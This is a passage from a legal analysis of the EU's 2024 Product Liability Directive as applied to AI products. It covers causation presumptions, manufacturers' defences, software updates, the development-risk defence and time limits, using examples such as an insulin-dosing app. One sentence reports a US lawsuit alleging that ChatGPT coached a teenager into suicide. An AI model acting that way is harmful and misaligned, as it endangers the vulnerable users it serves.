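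A court could instead ask whether both facts are likely to be true together. The patient would then need a combined probability above 50%, or about 71% for each fact if the two are independent and equally likely. Regeringen reads Article 10(4) as requiring the claimant to show that both facts are likely, but does not discuss how the probabilities combine.

If 100 patients had the same evidence, with a 60% probability for the defect and 60% for the causal link, a defect would have injured 36 of them. If no company rebutted the presumptions, all 100 would receive compensation under separate tests and none would under a combined test. Separate tests fit Article 10(4) better, because it names the defect and the causal link as separate things to prove. They also better fit the aim of recital 48, which is to stop a high standard of proof from undermining the right to compensation. But these figures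 give companies a serious argument for the combined test, and the Court of Justice may have to choose between the two.

### Harm that passes through a human decision

The patient, not the app, injected the insulin, and much of the harm linked to chatbots also depends on what a person decides to do with the output. The European Law Institute wrote its analysis in response to lawsuits in the United States, including one by parents who allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. The Institute expects similar cases in Europe and concludes that a companion chatbot offered to consumers would clearly be a product.

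Proving causation may be the bigger obstacle. The directive does not define a causal link, so national law determines whether a person's own decision breaks it. In some countries, for example, the answer depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and in others on whether it was a direct enough result. The European Law Institute adds, citing *Sanofi Pasteur*, that national rules must not undermine the directive's effectiveness.

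Both causation presumptions can apply to software, but they probably cannot settle on their own whether the law should hold a manufacturer responsible for what a user did after relying on a chatbot's answer. A court can presume from the evidence that the user relied on the answer, but responsibility for what followed is a legal judgment that cannot be decided by probability. The insulin case is easier because the app exists to make patients inject the recommended dose. A suicide case is harder, especially if other pressures, such as bullying, also contributed.

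A different problem arises if the app and another company's glucose sensor were both defective, and each defect is equally likely to be the sole cause of the faint. Neither defect is more than 50% likely to be the cause, so Article 10(4) may not help against either company. Article 10(3) could work better, because fainting is typical of both defects and each company would have to prove that its own defect did not cause the faint. Otherwise, the result depends on national rules about alternative causes, which the European Law Institute says differ significantly across the EU.

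### Vague terms and the burden of proof

Businesses object that "likely" and "excessive" are too vague. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to issue guidance on the Article 10 presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Guidance might make early settlements easier, but it would not bind the courts.

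Faegre Drinker also reported in June 2026 that the Finnish and Swedish drafts had dropped the word "excessive", which could make the presumption easier to use. After comments from business groups, the Swedish government (Regeringen) changed its wording in the August draft, which requires that full proof be impossible or possible only with "särskild svårighet" (particular difficulty). That still sounds less demanding than "excessive". The Finnish wording comes from a working group's February proposal, *Arbetsgruppens betänkande om produktansvar* (Päivärinne and Kaipomäki, 2026), and the final law may differ.

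These differences should matter less in court than they do on paper, because Article 3 requires maximum harmonisation. The larger risk is that judges in different countries will interpret "excessive" differently even where the wording is identical.

Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, objects more fundamentally that companies may end up having to prove that their products did not cause harm. According to Recital 48, the excessive-difficulty rule does not reverse the burden of proof, and the way the rule works supports this. If the company's evidence reduces the chance of a defect from 60% to 45%, a defect is no longer likely and the presumption does not apply, even if the company has not proved that the app was safe.

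The objection is stronger against the other presumptions. The company does have to disprove the defect, but only after the patient has proved that the app lacked a required logging function, and the burden shifts only on the issue of defect. It is also unsettled how convincing the company's evidence must be, and Regeringen leaves that to the courts.

Kuluttajaliitto (2026), the Finnish consumers' union, supports the presumptions because defects in complex products can be extremely hard to prove without the manufacturer's information. De Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, finds the directive only partly suited to digital evidence, even with the presumptions. One reason for concern is that manufacturers can rebut them. The insulin app's manufacturer can run its model thousands of times to show that its doses are usually accurate, and the patient would again have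 to find the money for an expert to check the results.

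## The manufacturer's defences and the 10- and 25-year limits

A claimant can still lose after proving the damage, the defect and the causal link, or after relying on presumptions that the defendant fails to rebut. The 2024 directive gives defendants seven defences (Article 11) and sets time limits for claims (Articles 16 and 17). The defendant must prove any defence it relies on.

| Who can use the defence | What that defendant must prove |
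|---|---|
| Manufacturer or importer | It did not place the product on the market or put it into service |
| Distributor | It did not make the product available on the market |
| Any defendant | The defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, or probably arose later |
| Any defendant | The defect is due to compliance with legal requirements |
| Any defendant | Scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect |
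| Manufacturer of a component | The defect comes from the design of the whole product, or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer |
| Business that modified the product | The defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect |

The defence of never having marketed the product also covers theft. Under recital 49, a manufacturer is not liable if someone else took the product out of the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. If a hacker stole an unreleased AI model and sold it as a medical chatbot, the model's developer would probably not be liable.

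Compliance with the law is a narrow defence, because the legal requirement must be "precisely the reason" for the defect (recital 49). Wagner thinks it would be a mistake to let the defence protect every product that meets the safety rules, particularly for new technologies, since the AI Act's requirements are general and mostly procedural. The maker of the insulin app could show that it had documented the risks and provided for human oversight, but neither duty required the app to recommend 9 units.

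A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market is liable as its manufacturer, unless the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to prove for a refurbished mower with new wheels and an old, faulty blade. A company that has retrained another firm's neural network may struggle to identify an unaffected part, because retraining can change the network's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

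### Defects that arise after the sale

If a product was safe when it reached the market and became dangerous later, the manufacturer is normally not liable. It only has to show that this is probable, which is often a lower standard of proof than claimants must meet. To do so, the mower's manufacturer might produce inspection records from 2027 and evidence that a repair shop later fitted the wrong bolts to the blade guard.

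Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to one of the following and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, such as the map data that a mower needs to find the edge of the lawn
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

These exceptions depend on what caused the defect. A manufacturer that can still update the mower's software therefore keeps the defence for the badly repaired blade guard, but loses it if an update makes the mower ignore small obstacles.

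Recital 50 applies the same rule to machine-learning algorithms. If the mower learns from the gardens it cuts and gradually becomes less safe, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that the mower was safe when sold. The result is less certain for a mower that learns offline and can't be updated, because the manufacturer may no longer control its software. The owner would then have to argue that the defect existed from the start, because the company designed a mower that could learn dangerous behaviour.

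Under recital 51, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates", yet a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary safety update can be liable for the resulting harm. Wagner calls the recital's sentence a mystery, because the threat of liability amounts to a duty. The owner of a mower with a security flaw cannot use the directive to demand an update, but can claim compensation if a hacker exploits the flaw and the mower injures someone. If the owner did not install an update that the manufacturer supplied, the manufacturer may keep its defence, and a court can also reduce the compensation because of the owner's negligence.

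The directive sets no minimum period of support. A manufacturer that ends updates in 2030 may still be able to send them, and the definition of control requires only that ability. On this reading, it can't regain the defence simply by choosing to stop. Courts may find that too strict for a cheap product near the end of its expected life, and recital 30 lets them consider expected lifespan when deciding how safe the product should have been.

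### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau traces the debate to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. A 1976 draft of the first product liability directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. Member states disagreed, and the 1985 compromise allowed the defence but let each state exclude it.

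In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice held that the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge. Recital 52 of the 2024 directive adopts this standard. The knowledge must be accessible, but it doesn't matter whether the manufacturer knew of it. If a university team has published a method that would reveal a flaw in the insulin app, a start-up that never read the paper can't use the defence. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation has made it harder to excuse ignorance of foreign research.

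The defence covers defects that could not have been discovered, so a developer that knows its chatbot invents drug doses can't use it by proving that nobody knows how to prevent this. Whether the chatbot is defective at all is a separate question under Article 7, and it might not be if the public is not entitled to expect better.

Under the 1985 directive, courts assessed knowledge at the time the product went into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Courts will probably require that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period. Read literally, "or" might let a manufacturer choose the launch date and ignore later discoveries, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the extension would achieve little if manufacturers could avoid it.

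Suppose the insulin app reaches the market in March 2027, researchers publish a test in 2029 that exposes its flaw, and the company continues to update the app. The defence should fail against a patient injured in 2030. The position of a patient injured in 2028 is less clear, because the test appeared while the company had control of the app but too late to prevent that injury. It would be fairer to consider only what people could have discovered before the injury, though Article 11 does not set that limit.

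### Unpredictable AI

Legal scholars disagree about whether the defence suits AI. Izquierdo Grau quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who expected it to play a key role for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms, even though its requirements are very strict. The manufacturer of a learning system that calculates insulin doses, for example, could argue that everyone knows such systems may fail, but nobody could have known this one would miscalculate doses for patients with one rare combination of conditions.

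Izquierdo Grau rejects this argument. A self-driving car's decisions are more predictable because they are based on data from its own journeys and from other cars in the fleet. He considers the remaining unpredictability an implicit risk of every AI product, and therefore a known one. The manufacturer can also update the product when new dangers appear. He was writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, but recital 32 of the final directive strengthens his case by keeping manufacturers liable for a product's unexpected behaviour.

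This argument seems to rule out the defence for medicines too, since doctors know that any new medicine may have unknown side effects, yet Izquierdo Grau would keep the defence for medicines. Recital 32 also explains when a product is defective, while the development-risk defence matters only once a court has found a defect. And Article 18 lets states exclude the defence for specific categories of product, which would be unnecessary for AI if the defence never applied to it.

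Manufacturers will still find it hard to prove that a particular AI failure was undiscoverable. Suppose the insulin app gives a dangerous dose in one of every 10 million randomly chosen simulated cases. The probability that a test of *n* cases finds at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)*ⁿ*, which is about 10% for a million cases and about 95% for 30 million. If the company could have run 30 million simulations and checked the doses against a standard formula, the defect looks discoverable even if it never did. A failure that depends on how a real patient reacts to the app's advice is much harder to simulate.

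The result may also depend on how the claimant describes the defect. Even if nobody could have found the particular error, the patient could argue that the app lacked a maximum dose or a warning for unusual results. The company would then have to show that nobody could have discovered the need for such a safeguard, which would be very difficult because the risk of wrong doses is well known.

Wagner argues that foreseeability is part of the definition of a defect, so a manufacturer would be liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. This would help manufacturers more than the defence does, because the claimant must prove the defect. But it fits poorly with recital 32, at least if "unexpected behaviour" includes the particular harm that occurred.

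### Countries that exclude the defence

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have stopped member states from excluding the development-risk defence, but the Council restored that option. Under Article 18, a state can keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve a public interest and cover only specific categories of product. A state that wants to introduce one must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

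Izquierdo Grau lists exclusions from the development risk defence for medicines and food in Spain, and for blood and pharmaceutical products in France and Germany. Germany's Medicines Act of 1976 made drug manufacturers liable for development risks, though Germany otherwise allows the defence. The 2024 directive preserves special liability systems that existed on 30 July 1985, so the German rule for medicines may not depend on Article 18.

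According to most accounts, Finland and Luxembourg have excluded the defence for all products, and Hungary has excluded it for medicines. But Wagner writes that most states have disallowed it. The notifications due this month should help establish how many states have excluded it.

A state could try to exclude the defence for AI. An exclusion for AI medical devices would probably be specific enough, but one for all software containing AI might not be. Izquierdo Grau welcomes the Commission's involvement as a way to keep national rules uniform, but a state can ignore the Commission's opinion. Whether the manufacturer of an insulin app has the defence could therefore depend on the country.

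### Three years to sue and ten years to expiry

A claimant has three years to sue (the limitation period), counted from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and a liable company. A patient who faints in 2028 but has no reason to suspect the insulin app until a recall in 2030 can sue until 2033. National law determines what pauses or restarts this period.

The right to compensation also ends ten years after the product reached the market (the expiry period), whatever the claimant knew, unless they have sued by then. For a mower, the ten years presumably run from the sale of the individual machine into the supply chain. The starting date for software is less clear. If a patient downloads a 2027 version of the app in 2030, the company will argue that the period began in 2027, while the patient will argue that it began in 2030, when this copy first became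 available.

The Court of Justice considered the old ten-year limit in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-338/24, summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026*, 2026). LF received a vaccine in 2003, had side effects, and learned in 2008 that she had macrophagic myofasciitis, a muscle disease. She sued in 2020, and the French courts initially dismissed her claim as too late.

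In June 2025 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advised the Court, objected to applying the ten-year limit unconditionally to people with progressive illnesses. Tulibacka (2025) expected a major shift in EU product liability if the judges agreed, but on 26 March 2026 the Court upheld the limit, reasoning that a progressive illness is likely to become definitively apparent within ten years. The three-year period starts once the claimant knows of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer, even if the illness is still getting worse. The claimant can then sue, and national law may allow a further award if the illness progresses.

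The Court also held that LF could bring a claim based on the manufacturer's fault. Such a claim has its own national time limits. According to the Court of Justice's press release on Medina's opinion, a manufacturer may be at fault, for example, if it keeps selling a product after learning that it is unsafe.

### Twenty-five years for latent injuries

The 2024 directive extends the expiry period to 25 years if the claimant could not sue within ten years because a personal injury was latent. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *When does the Clock Start?* presents this as answering the concern about latent injuries under the old limit. The extension does help people whose illnesses appear late, but it would not have helped LF, who was diagnosed after five years.

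In 2022, the Commission proposed a 15-year limit for latent injuries, and Parliament and the Council settled on 25 years during their negotiations. Recital 57 explains why latent injuries need a longer period but gives no reason for choosing 25 years.

For example, an AI program for planning radiotherapy might be marketed on 1 March 2027 with a flaw that directs too much radiation at healthy tissue. If two patients develop cancer decades later as a result, the normal ten-year period will have ended on 1 March 2037, before either of them could know of the injury.

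| When the patient learns of the cancer, the defect and the manufacturer | End of the three years | End of the 25 years | Deadline for suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2045 | 1 June 2048 | 1 March 2052 | 1 June 2048 |
| 1 June 2051 | 1 June 2054 | 1 March 2052 | 1 March 2052 |

The second patient has only nine months. If that patient discovered the cancer in 2051 but could not trace it to the program until April 2052, they would have no claim under the directive. The period starts when the product is marketed, not when the patient is treated, so an illness has nine years less to appear in a patient treated in 2036 than in one treated in 2027.

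The extension covers only latent injuries. If the program burns a patient's skin in 2040, the injury is obvious at once, so the extension does not apply and the right to compensation will have expired in 2037. The rule can also give a patient who discovers an injury earlier less time to sue. A patient who discovers a latent cancer in January 2037 may have only until the ten-year limit on 1 March, while one who discovers it in April has three years. A court could avoid this by accepting that latency left the first patient too little time to prepare a case.

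### Restarting the expiry period

A substantial modification starts a new expiry period because the law then treats the product as new. If product safety rules set no threshold for what counts as substantial, Article 4(18) requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing hazard or increase the risk.

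A routine security update to the radiotherapy program would not meet this test. An unforeseen update that lets the program adjust doses during treatment, creating a new hazard, probably would. If the company released it on 1 March 2035, the ten-year period for the modified program would end in 2045 and the 25-year period in 2060. Patients treated before the update would not benefit from these new periods, because the older version caused their injuries.

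If an AI system's continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the new period starts when the change "is actually made" (recital 40). This date may be hard to identify if the system changes slightly every day. A claimant would need records showing when the system's performance first differed enough from the original to count as a substantial modification.

A manufacturer can reduce the chance that the time limit restarts by using its initial risk assessment to describe how the product is likely to change. However, that assessment could weaken a development-risk defence. A company that wrote in 2027 that its product's learning might increase radiation doses would struggle to argue later that nobody could have discovered the danger.

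### Late diagnosis, insurance and lost evidence

Any fixed limit will bar some people's claims before they know they are ill. The main argument for accepting this is that manufacturers and insurers need to know when their liability ends. Recital 57 adds that products age and safety standards rise. In *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive*, the law firm Linklaters welcomed the 2026 judgment partly because it keeps these risks insurable.

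That concern is reasonable, but the extension applies only to personal injuries that are slow to appear, and most harm from software will probably appear quickly. Long-delayed claims are more likely to involve medicines, implants or radiation. The Commission's 2030 evaluation must cover the availability of product liability insurance, but it will come long before anyone can bring a claim that relies on the 25-year period.

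Lost evidence is a more serious problem, and it affects both sides. The AI Act's ten-year record-keeping duty will have ended by 2051, so a patient who sues then may find no test results from 2027 and may therefore lack enough evidence even for the excessive-difficulty presumption. The manufacturer may have lost the records it needs to prove that the defect arose later. It could reconstruct the scientific knowledge of 2027 from published papers, but might not be able to establish what its own tests could have found.

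The company may also no longer exist. Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes in that case, but does not require them to. A duty to keep safety records for 25 years would make the longer expiry period much more useful for products that can cause latent injuries.
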